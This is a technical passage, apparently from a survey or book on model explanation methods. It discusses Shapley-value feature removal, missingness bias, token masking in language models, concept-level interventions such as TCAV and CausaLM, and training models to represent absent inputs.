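The total to divide is 1 with the fixed baseline. With the draws it is 1/2, because the average output is 1/2. Conditional removal gives half of that total to x₂, a feature the model never reads, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. Removing x₁ alone when x₂ is 1 has an effect of 0, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses, because a conditional draw restores x₁ = 1.

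Janzing and colleagues conclude that conditional removal is the wrong notion of dropping a feature. They distinguish an applicant's actual income from the number in the income cell. In the world, income may depend on education, age and much else. Inside the computer, the cells are simply causes of the output, and an analyst can overwrite one without changing the others. In the notation used earlier for the sprinkler,

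E[output | do(kept features = their values)] = E[f(kept values, the rest drawn independently of them)]

where E means the average. Nobody needs to know how the facts are related in the world to compute this. The originators of SHAP had justified it with conditional draws and used independent ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues thought the approximation was right and the justification wrong, and wrote partly to stop others from "improving" the software.

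The opposing view is that an explanation should show what a feature reveals. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional removal is the only option consistent with the axioms of probability, and that it allows the scores to measure information. It also avoids evaluating the model on combinations of values that cannot occur.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say that both camps are right about different tasks, because independent removal is true to the model and conditional removal is true to the data. They trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left out body mass index. Independent removal gave body mass index no credit, but conditional removal gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. Chen and colleagues suggest that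 conditional removal could therefore expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive attribute its designers excluded. It might, but in the two-feature example x₂ got credit merely for matching x₁. Such credit shows a correlation, and finding out what the model does with it takes a separate check.

Each of their other two experiments favours a different approach. For applicants in a large loan dataset, they ranked features by each method and set the top ones to their average values, one after another. The ranking from independent removal reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost inevitable because, in a linear model, the Shapley value under independent removal is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly the change this test produces. The other experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and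 a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had happened to skip. Spreading credit this way suits a biologist choosing genes for the next experiment, but not an applicant asking why this bank's program refused her.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for causal relations between features and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. If a pay rise would also reduce an applicant's debts, the method counts both effects. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends independent draws for explaining a model and conditional or causal draws for explaining the wider system around it. It uses "interventional" only for interventions on the facts, while Janzing and colleagues use the word for interventions on the cells,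 which is a different calculation. In 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still described the choice as a source of controversy.

Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better argument on whether this model's prediction would have been different, since that question is about what the program does with its inputs, although their answer has a drawback.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

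Independent removal fills in x₂ with a value that doesn't depend on x₁, so half the time it turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in the data. This doesn't change the output of the model f = x₁. But consider g = x₁ + 10·(x₁ − x₂)², which gives the same output as f on every row that can occur. When x₂ is removed at (1, 1), g returns 1 half the time and 11 the other half, for an average of 6. The removal effect is therefore 1 − 6 = −5, even though x₂ never affected a real prediction.

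In one sense −5 is true to the model, since g does return 11 at (1, 0), but nothing in the training data determined that value. Such an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dilemma in which conditional removal requires a further model of how the features are related, and independent removal tests the model on out-of-distribution inputs. The use of these inputs is the main objection to removal, and it applies equally to fixed baselines.

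In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much blank patches harm image classifiers. They removed 16 × 16-pixel patches from photographs and compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so they had to black out the patches. ViT-S, a vision transformer, reads an image as a set of patch tokens, so they could drop the tokens for the removed patches.

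When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each image, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and were largely unrelated to the picture once a quarter of it was gone. The researchers named this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S often kept its original prediction, and when the prediction changed, it was usually to a related class.

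They then tested how the bias affects LIME, a popular method that switches off random parts of an input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. They computed LIME explanations of ResNet-50 using eight colours to blank out regions. For any two colours, the lists of most important regions agreed hardly more than random lists would. They also removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, its own explanation did no better than a random one or one made for a different network, while for ViT-S, its own explanation did best.

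This comparison changes both the architecture and the removal method, and the transformer's explanations agree across colours by construction, because dropping a token involves no colour. A further experiment isolates the cause better because it keeps the architecture the same. When the researchers retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches missing, it kept its predictions far better under removal, and its own explanation beat the others. The original failure therefore came largely from the network not having been trained on images with black squares.

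### Why a strange input is a problem

This does not obviously count against removal as a way to explain a given model. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise this doubt in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. An earlier argument, from the work behind ROAR (a test that retrains the model after removal), was that one cannot tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because the analyst replaced some features and the prediction changed.

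Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence, and removing features can produce one that doesn't. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the analyst removes a word by replacing it with a mask token. Every removal effect then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which was not in the training data for this task. That output comes mainly from the model's starting point and random initial settings. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned" because it conveys something other than what its audience expects. Similarly, the output of the function g at (1, 0) is a fact about g, but it doesn't reflect anything g learned from the data.

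They compared five ways of removing words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, language models they had trained as classifiers, with ten random seeds for each. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or used attention masking, which stops the network from reading a word's position. On film reviews, replacing a word's vector with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Cutting the words out reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking.

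Hase and colleagues also searched for the set of words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. Their search starts from ten random sets, changes them step by step, and keeps a change only if it helps, using up to about 1,000 passes through the model. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the words it found lowered confidence by 72.8 points on average. Random search with the same limit lowered it by 55.8 points, and LIME by 52.0. Searching over sets also handles cases like max(a, b), where removing either input alone has no effect.

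### Four replies

One reply is to replace the removed words with realistic text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used a second language model to rewrite the important words, and the edited texts stayed in distribution even for models that had no training on the task. Rankings of explanation methods were consistent across such rewrites, but changed when the researchers erased or masked the words. However, replacing a feature doesn't show what the model would predict if the feature were absent. If the editor turns "the waiter was rude" into "the waiter was friendly", the test compares rudeness with friendliness. Hase and colleagues found that averaging over plausible substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. They interpreted lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs were more unusual, but a fluent substitute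 can also change the right answer.

Another reply is to delete the tokens, as Jain and colleagues did. That worked for a vision transformer, where each remaining patch keeps a label for its position in the image. But when words are deleted from a sentence, the words on either side become adjacent, and the result may be ungrammatical or mean something else.

A model can also be trained on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random, and kept the original label. Accuracy under removal rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. In the retrained models, removing the words that the search found on the yes-or-no questions lowered confidence by 47.8 points instead of 72.8. Hase and colleagues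 take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores. But the retrained model had also been trained to answer from fragments, so it may actually have depended less on any particular words. As with other kinds of retraining, the result is a different model from the one whose decision needed explaining.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs without changing the model. They fit a linear adjustment to the logits so that predictions on inputs with missing features match those on complete inputs. For a model with two classes, the adjustment has only six parameters. Across medical images, tables and exam questions (answered by Llama-3.1-8B), it often reduced missingness bias at least as much as retraining did. They conclude that the bias is often superficial.

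Their measure of bias is the shift in how often the model predicts each class once features are missing. Removing features can cause such a shift without any bias, just as a radiologist who sees only half of each scan will report fewer tumours. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan that the model called healthy while the tumour was still visible, which is clearly an error. But fitting the adjustment to reproduce the original prediction, whichever features are missing, could also shrink some genuine effects of removal.

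### Removing tokens from large language models

Removal has become a common way to study large language models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a token's influence as the effect of removing it. The same difficulties arise here in a new form, because these models are trained on all kinds of text, and it is hard to tell which deletions produce inputs unlike their training data.

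*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) removed single tokens from reasoning problems given to gpt-5.2. On one problem, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to about 0%. A person would consider that token irrelevant to the problem, so the result shows that the model is brittle. It is less clear whether the model relied on the word "hard", because the deletion also leaves the fragment "-working" in the prompt, and the model may have reacted to that. Deleting the whole word, or replacing it with "diligent", would help distinguish these two explanations.

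*TabSHAP* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tables written out as text. Deleting part of "Age: 50" can leave "Age: 0", a false statement about the person, so the method removes the whole field, both name and value.

Researchers disagree about whether to delete words or mask them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token and says this avoids out-of-distribution artefacts. *ICE* (2026) found the opposite with GPT-2, an older model that predicts text one token at a time. In 100 film-review examples, an attention-based explanation had a win rate of 59.8% when the researchers deleted words and about 13% when they replaced them with an "unknown" or padding token. For a gradient-based explanation, the figures were 52.8% and about 22%. The paper attributes the drop to degenerate outputs under masking. BERT did comparatively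 well with mask tokens because its pretraining included them, and there is no reason to expect the same of a model trained without them.

Several recent papers prefer attention masking as a compromise. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it because deletion shifts the position of every later token and requires tokenizing the text again. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read images and text together, compared masking with five alternatives, including grey, black and blurred patches. It chose masking, arguing that a black patch still carries information.

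An existing, softer form of removal tests an explanation by keeping each word of the prompt with a probability equal to its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026) found a flaw in this procedure in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. For a ten-word prompt, an explanation with an average score of 0.6 keeps six words on average, while one with an average of 0.3 keeps three, so the first may look better only because more of the prompt survives. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every explanation keeps the same expected number of words. However, each word in a given run is either intact or replaced by zeros, so the model still receives inputs with abrupt gaps.

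Deleting a passage and marking it as missing also have different effects. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether language models notice omissions from a text. Marking the omissions with "<missing line>" improved the models' performance by 41.9% on average. The paper's hypothesis is that a deletion leaves no position for the model to attend to. A model that reads a shortened prompt may therefore behave as if the missing text had never been there, while a visible gap can lead it to reason about what is missing. Someone who asks what the model would have done without a sentence usually means a prompt that never contained it.

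*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing scores only when they come from the same removal method. Using several methods on the same decision would be more informative, since an effect that appears under deletion, attention masking and plausible replacement is hard to attribute to any one method. Where the methods disagree, the model has no consistent response to the feature's absence. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to train a consistent response into the model, with an objective that teaches it what "no information at this position" means.

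## The case for intervening on a named concept

Deleting a word from a text does not always remove the concept it refers to. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) discuss a news commentary on a State of the Union address by Donald Trump. They expect that a program trained to recognise which politician a text discusses would probably still identify him if his name were deleted, because clues to his identity are spread over the whole article. A better mask token does not solve this problem. Some researchers conclude that an explanation should change the concept itself.

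1. People give reasons in concepts, not in pixels or tokens.
2. A reason is something that made a difference to the outcome.
3. Only an intervention separates a concept that drives a model's output from one that merely accompanies it.
4. An explanation should therefore report how the output changes when someone intervenes on a concept.

All the main proponents accept the first premise. Bjøru and colleagues observe that models process pixels, graphs and tokens equally well, while human communication relies on meaningful units. Feder and colleagues add that a text's topic or sentiment can push a model towards a prediction even though no input feature explicitly encodes it. Goyal and colleagues point out a practical advantage, which is that there are far fewer changes to try among concepts than among pixels, since an image has millions of pixels with hundreds of possible values each.

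Bjøru and colleagues support the second premise with research on how people explain things to one another. They argue that everyday explanations are implicitly causal, so people will read an explanation of a model causally too, and a method that produces causal explanations needs no extra instructions on how to interpret them. Goyal and colleagues claim only that a concept's causal effect on a trained model's output is "a form of explanation in and of itself", and they offer no general theory of reasons. Overdetermination, where removing either of two causes alone changes nothing, makes the premise doubtful as a general claim.

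Of the premises, only the third has experimental support. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures of a single coloured bar into horizontal and vertical. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red, and the rest were green. Repainting the test bars in the other colour had an average effect of 0.00 on the output, yet the average outputs for red and green bars differed by 0.21. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so even a perfect classifier that ignores colour will call red bars horizontal 20 percentage points more often than green bars. With a split of 99% and 1%, the network did use colour, and repainting had an effect of 0.58, while the difference between red and green bars was 1.00.

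A statistician with a complete list of the factors that link two concepts could sometimes correct for them without intervening. Goyal and colleagues consider this hopeless for natural images, because nobody has such a list.

### The causal concept effect

For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect on a model f as

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

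where X is an input and E is the average over inputs. In medical statistics this is the average treatment effect, with the concept as the treatment and the model's output as the outcome. For a concept with more than two values, the analyst chooses two of them to compare. The measure has since spread beyond images and text, and *TimeSAE* (2026) applies it to models of time series.

An average over all inputs does not explain a single decision. For that there is an individual version, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, use for restaurant reviews. For an input x in which the concept has the value c, the effect of changing it to c′ is

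ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), background of x] − f(x)

The background is everything about the case outside the concepts, and it stays the same. For a coloured bar, it includes the bar's position and width, and for a review, it is one diner's evening at one restaurant. The formula still contains an average because the same evening could lead to several texts. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, have a language model write the texts with all randomness switched off, so there is only one text and no need to average.

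Goyal and colleagues give an example with photographs of celebrities. They trained a classifier to tell women from men on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one woman with glasses, it gave "woman" a probability of 0.88. For a generated copy of the photograph without the glasses, the probability was 0.40. The individual effect of taking the glasses away is therefore −0.48. (The removal effect defined earlier subtracts in the other order, so it would be +0.48.)

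Making a copy of the image without the glasses requires a process that turns concepts into pixels. Goyal and colleagues include this process in their definition as a function g that takes all the concepts and some random noise and returns an image. The effect of "car" on the same classifier may depend on the process, and may differ between scenes where the same car is pasted into every street and scenes of real traffic.

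### Total and direct effects

Changing one concept may change others. Feder and colleagues imagine a program that reads doctors' notes and decides whether to keep a patient in hospital. The note mentions both the patient's depression and the treatment the doctor recommends, which the depression influences.

Suppose a description of depression raises the program's logit for "keep" by 2, a recommendation of admission raises it by 3, and the doctor recommends admission exactly when the patient is depressed. Removing the depression from the note but leaving the recommendation in lowers the logit by 2, which is the direct effect. But if the patient had not been depressed, the doctor would not have recommended admission either, and the logit would have been 5 lower, which is the total effect.

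Published definitions disagree on whether the causal concept effect is a direct or a total effect. Goyal and colleagues overwrite one concept and hold the others fixed, which gives a direct effect. Toker and colleagues let the change pass through a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, before the language model writes the new text. They hold only the background noise fixed, so theirs is a total effect. Two papers could therefore report different causal concept effects for the same concept and model without either being wrong.

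Bjøru and colleagues argue for the total effect, because the direct effect depends on which concepts the analyst lists. Take a classifier that predicts from a photograph whether someone is young. If youth is the only concept on the list, its whole effect counts as direct. If the analyst adds grey hair and glasses, part of the effect becomes indirect. If the list covers every visible feature of a face, the direct effect of youth is zero. The total effect is the same in all three cases.

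This is a good reason to report a direct effect only with the list of concepts it depends on. But the total effect mixes facts about the model with facts about the world. A classifier that used only hair colour would still show a total effect of age, because age turns hair grey. The total effect shows whether older people fare worse under the classifier, but finding out what the classifier responds to also requires the direct effects.

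### Absence and the opposite value

The question "What if the service had not been rude?" can mean two things. Abraham and colleagues illustrate them with the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". One edit removes the waiter, so the review no longer mentions service, and the other makes the waiter friendly.

They measured both changes on a BERT model they had trained to predict a review's rating from one to five stars. The table gives the average change in the predicted rating, in stars.

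| Concept | Negative to not mentioned | Negative to positive | Positive to not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.00 | +1.90 | −0.82 |
| Service | +0.89 | +1.42 | −0.45 |

By the first measure, bad service lowered a restaurant's rating by 0.89 stars, and by the second, 1.42. Both are correct answers to different questions, much as the effect of removing a feature depends on the baseline. Reviews that don't mention service get ratings closer to those of reviews that praise it than to those of reviews that complain about it.

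Some concepts hardly have an absent value. Feder and colleagues note that an English text about a person usually shows that person's sex through words such as "he" and "her". The natural comparison is therefore with the other sex. A rejected applicant who asks whether her sex mattered probably has that comparison in mind.

### TCAV: a slope in the direction of a concept

TCAV also relies on the first premise, but it measures how sensitive the prediction is to the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes the procedure using the concept "striped" and the class "zebra" as an example.

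1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network as far as some layer, and record the activations, the numbers that this layer passes on.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra picture x, measure how fast the logit for "zebra" rises as the activations move slightly in the direction v.

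Write a for the activations of x and h for the rest of the network, from that layer to the logit. The sensitivity in step 4 is then

S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

where ∇h(a) is the list of gradients with respect to the activations, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The final score is a proportion:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

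The method needs no retraining, and some of the paper's experiments used only 30 pictures to define a concept. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so the paper repeats step 3, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keeps a concept only if its scores reliably differ from 0.5.

A high score does not show that the concept matters much, because the score depends only on the sign of S(x). The score is 1.0 whether S(x) is 0.001 for every zebra or 50 for every zebra. The repeated runs test whether the score is stable, not whether the slopes are large.

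A high TCAV score also doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Goyal and colleagues trained a network on horizontal and vertical bars, with 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars coloured red. The network learned to ignore colour, and repainting the bars didn't change its predictions, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They think the correlation between colour and orientation in the data probably caused the high score.

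A made-up layer with two activations shows how this could happen. The first activation encodes orientation, the second encodes colour, and the logit equals the first, so colour has no influence. In the data, most green bars are vertical, so a linear classifier separating green from red may also put a little weight on orientation. Suppose the resulting vector is v = (0.1, 0.995). The gradient of the logit is (1, 0), so S(x) = 0.1 for every picture and the score is 1.0. Moving along the colour activation alone would have given 0.

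A result in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* itself suggests that concept vectors pick up what accompanies a concept. When pictures of stripes were sorted by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits and ties.

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) contrasts the causal concept effect with the "correlational sensitivity" of such vectors. That term fits step 3, which derives the direction from observed examples. Step 4 is a small intervention on the activations, though possibly in a direction that mixes several concepts. Using a direction that doesn't mix them would remove the confusion between colour and orientation, but the result would still be a slope, so saturation would still cause problems.

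### CausaLM: making a copy of the model forget

To measure a concept's effect on the prediction for a single text, an analyst needs a second text that differs only in that concept. In 2021, Feder and colleagues considered such texts too hard to generate automatically, so they changed the model's representation of the text instead.

Suppose a news commentary calls Trump's performance "masterful" but also calls him "petty" and "vindictive", and a classifier labels the piece as negative. The classifier may be responding to the adjectives, or it may have learned to treat any text about this politician as negative. Comparing texts with and without such adjectives can't show which explanation is right, because a commentator's opinion of a politician influences which adjectives she chooses. The adjectives are the treated concept, whose effect is being measured, and the politician is a control concept,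 which the model must still represent.

BERT learned its representation of language by guessing hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. CausaLM continues this training with two further tasks, and minimises

loss = hidden-word loss + next-sentence loss + control loss − λ × treated loss

The control loss is small if a classifier attached to BERT correctly predicts the politician's political orientation. The treated loss is small if a second attached classifier correctly predicts whether a hidden word was an adjective. Because the treated loss has a minus sign, training changes BERT's own parameters to make the second classifier fail, while the classifier itself is still trained to predict correctly. The number λ sets how strongly the treated loss affects BERT's parameters. If the training succeeds, the resulting copy of BERT no longer represents adjectives but still represents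 the politician.

Feder and colleagues then train one sentiment classifier on the original BERT and one on the forgetful copy, and run both on the same texts. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. If the first classifier gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Their estimate of the effect is the average of these sums over all test texts.

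They checked these estimates against effects they measured by editing the texts. They deleted every adjective from product and film reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated 33,738 sentences from templates and swapped the names and pronouns. In "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", for example, they replaced Sara with Dan to change the gender or with Nia to change the race. The classifiers had to identify the mood of these sentences. Each concept had three versions of the data, with an increasingly strong correlation between the concept and the correct label.

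| Concept | Correlation with label | Effect measured by editing | CausaLM estimate | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| Adjectives | 0.40 | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 |
| Adjectives | 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 |
| Gender | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
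| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| Race | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 |

The last column compares texts that have the concept with texts that don't, without intervention. CausaLM came within 0.04 of the measured effect every time. A method that erases a concept from the representation without protecting control concepts did much worse, with estimates from 0.313 to 0.437 for gender and from 0.591 to 0.650 for race. Feder and colleagues suggest that it may have also erased related information.

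These results are impressive, but the comparison with the last column favors CausaLM. The measured effect is the average of the absolute changes in each text, whereas the last column is the absolute value of a difference between averages. If swapping the name raises the probability of "joy" by 0.2 in half of the sentences and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the first calculation gives 0.2 for that class and the second gives 0. Part of the gap could therefore come from the formulas rather than the lack of an intervention. Absolute values also prevent random differences between two separately trained classifiers from cancelling out. This may be why CausaLM's estimate for race was three times the measured effect when the true effect was tiny.

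The reference values also have limits. For adjectives, the "true" effect is the effect of deleting words, the method that intervening on concepts was meant to improve on. Feder and colleagues concede that deletion measures the literal impact of adjectives, not the more abstract notion that interests them. For gender and race, they compare a model that has forgotten the concept with texts in which the concept has switched to another value, so they use the concept's absence to estimate the effect of switching it. They acknowledge this limitation too. The close agreement in the table does not guarantee similar agreement for other concepts.

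Topics were harder still, because nobody can remove a review's topic and leave the rest unchanged. Feder and colleagues therefore had no measured effect to compare with their estimates, so they checked whether the estimates were plausible. In the version of the data with the weakest correlation, making BERT forget a topic typical of films had an estimated effect of 0.207 on film reviews, 0.185 on DVD reviews and 0.140 on electronics reviews. A topic typical of books had its largest estimated effect on book reviews, at 0.131, and its smallest on electronics reviews, at 0.034. This ordering is plausible, but it does not show that the sizes are right.

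They also tested whether the copy still encoded the target concept. Classifiers trained on it could identify gender and adjectives only slightly better than chance, though removal was less complete for race and topics. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. However, the copy is a second model with its own sentiment classifier, so the estimate compares two models rather than measuring the concept's effect within one.

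### A causal model in front of the classifier

Bjøru and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and build a model of the world in front of it. Their framework has three parts:

- a causal model over the concepts, which specifies how each concept depends on others and on unobserved factors;
- a map that turns the concepts, together with everything else in the picture, into an input, and can also be run backwards to read the concepts off an input;
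- the classifier that needs explaining.

To explain one decision, the analyst reads off the concepts, sets one of them to a new value and lets the causal model update whatever depends on it. The map then produces a new picture, and the classifier labels it. Since the causal model may allow several outcomes, the result is a probability. For a picture x that received the label y, and some other label y′, it is

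probability of sufficiency = P(label would be y′ under do(C = c′) | x, label is y)

In words, it is the probability that changing the concept to c′ would have been enough to change the decision.

Bjøru and colleagues tried this on photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that sorts people into young and old. It classified one woman as young, and still did when they made her old without changing her hair colour or adding glasses. It classified her as old when she also had grey hair, glasses or both. According to the causal model, ageing would have caused at least one of those changes with a probability of 0.121, so the probability of sufficiency, which reflects the total effect of ageing, is 0.121. If the analyst treats the concepts as independent, ageing doesn't change her hair or eyesight, so only its direct effect counts and the probability is 0.

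Among people classified as young, adding grey hair to those without it was enough to change the label in 31.8% of cases, while adding glasses was enough in 0.2%. Grey hair changed the label for 58.0% of men and 18.1% of women. A bank or an employer would want to know this about a classifier before using it. Bjøru and colleagues warn, however, that the generated pictures with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have influenced the results.

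Bjøru and colleagues also compared their scores with TCAV on a second classifier, which judged whether people were attractive. Among young women whom the classifier had called unattractive and who did not have arched eyebrows, adding arched eyebrows changed the label in 3.4% of cases. Yet arched eyebrows had the highest TCAV score of any concept, 0.995. For men, the figures were 0.3% and 0.977. Some of this gap is expected, since even a tiny increase in the classifier's output counts fully towards a TCAV score but may not change the label. But the two methods also disagreed about the direction of the effect. Removing arched eyebrows from men who had them made the classifier call 21.4% of them attractive, whereas the TCAV score for removal was 0.011. Bjøru and colleagues suspect that concepts correlated with arched eyebrows influenced the TCAV scores.

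The probability of sufficiency also misses some effects, because it counts only changes of label. If removing someone's glasses lowered a score from 0.99 to 0.55 and the threshold was 0.5, the probability of sufficiency would be 0, although the individual causal concept effect would be −0.44. The 0 is the right answer for an applicant who wants to know whether the decision would have been different, but it could hide a serious problem from someone checking the model for bias.

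The framework also requires a great deal of knowledge. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model as the expert to decide which concepts cause which, and the resulting graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, which they defend as shorthand for social expectations. They also had to specify how each concept responds to its causes, such as what share of people would not go grey at any age. Data cannot fully determine these choices. Sometimes the causal models that fit the data and the graph give similar answers. For the probability that makeup would make the classifier call a young woman attractive, they all gave a value between 0.401 and 0.442. For rare kinds of cases, the range can run from 0 to 1, so two analysts with equally well-fitting models could give the same person opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.

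## The case for training a model to represent absence

Gradients, removal tests and concept interventions all start from a model that has already been trained. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, think this causes these methods' problems. Ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions, so it doesn't determine how the model should respond when part of the input is missing. They propose defining "absent" before training starts and training the model on examples of it.

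### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions, each relative to a set of interventions that the analyst cares about.

- Agreement: the scores predict what the interventions do. If Δ is the change in a logit when the analyst intervenes and runs the model again, and Δ̂ is the change that the scores alone imply, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a stated tolerance.
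- Validity: the model met such interventions in training, or its training explicitly prepared it for them.

According to the paper, gradients fail on agreement when the intervention removes a word. The saturated function from earlier, for example, would need a tolerance of at least 1. Occlusion with zeros or random tokens fails on validity instead, because the altered inputs are out of distribution.

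The verdicts on the gradient and occlusion both depend on which interventions are considered. The gradient perfectly matches the change in the prediction if only tiny changes to the input count. When the intervention is removing one feature, occlusion is a perfect match because its scores are the measured changes. The objection to occlusion is therefore entirely about validity, which depends on whether training can prepare a model for missing inputs.

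Madsen and colleagues accept that a gradient can stand in for removing a word if the model is roughly linear between the input with the word and the input without it. They add that a user given a finished model might not be able to tell whether this holds. She could find out by removing the word and running the model again, but then she would no longer need the gradient.

Another argument for deciding how to represent absence before training is that two models with nearly the same accuracy can give contradictory explanations of the same input. If both models use the same list of concepts and the same stand-in for absence, fixed in advance, their explanations at least describe the effect of removing the same concepts in the same way. The explanations may still differ, because each training run ends with different parameters.

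### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) had already tried this on classifiers in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They started from RoBERTa, a model pretrained to fill in masked words. Such pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of the words, while a removal test may mask any share up to the whole text. Fine-tuning for a new task can also erase what a model learned about the mask token. So during fine-tuning, Madsen et al. left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in each text of the other half.

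Because the masking belongs to the model's only fine-tuning, the model under test is also the one that makes the decisions.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compared nine ways of scoring tokens on 16 datasets. They masked the top-scoring tokens in steps, for example 10% at a time, and recomputed the scores after each step. They counted a method as faithful only if the model's performance fell further than under random masking. Methods that mask tokens were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones, although training the model to represent absence made some gradient-based methods more faithful too. The test favours masking methods because it defines importance by masking, but that definition also suits a question about absence.

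### A token for "no information here"

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, applies the idea to pretraining. In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February announcement, the company called it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts people understand, and to training data. Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it and never meet a gap. Steerling-8B learns by repairing damaged text:

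1. Draw a number t between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with the mask token with probability t.
3. Predict the original tokens from whatever is still visible.
4. Adjust the parameters to make the original tokens more probable.

The model generates text by starting with a block of 64 mask tokens and filling them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about. When Madsen and colleagues later trained it to follow instructions, they masked the user's words as well as the answers, so that masking part of a prompt would stay in distribution. If the masking probability t is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, every number of masks is equally likely too. A 100-token dialogue then has exactly one mask about 1% of the time, so training includes such inputs, but not often.

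The mask token does not quite mean "absent", however. In training it always hid a real token. A model that had learned the task perfectly would respond to a mask by averaging over the words it might hide:

P(output | rest) = sum over words w of P(w | rest) × P(output | rest, w)

Given the text "The waiter was rude and slammed down the plates. The service was", a model might give "terrible" a probability of 0.8 as the next word. With "busy" in place of "rude", the probability would be 0.3. If the slammed plates make "rude" 90% likely and "busy" 10% likely, then masking the word gives "terrible" a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The removal effect is only 0.05, because the rest of the text largely predicts the masked word.

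Masking a word is conditional removal, which Janzing and colleagues rejected because it can assign importance to a feature the model never uses. Their objection is weaker here because the model itself infers the hidden word from its neighbours, so the result describes the model's own behaviour. But masking only shows what the model predicts when a word is hidden, which may differ from what it would predict for a review that never mentioned the waiter's manner.

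### Splitting a logit into concepts

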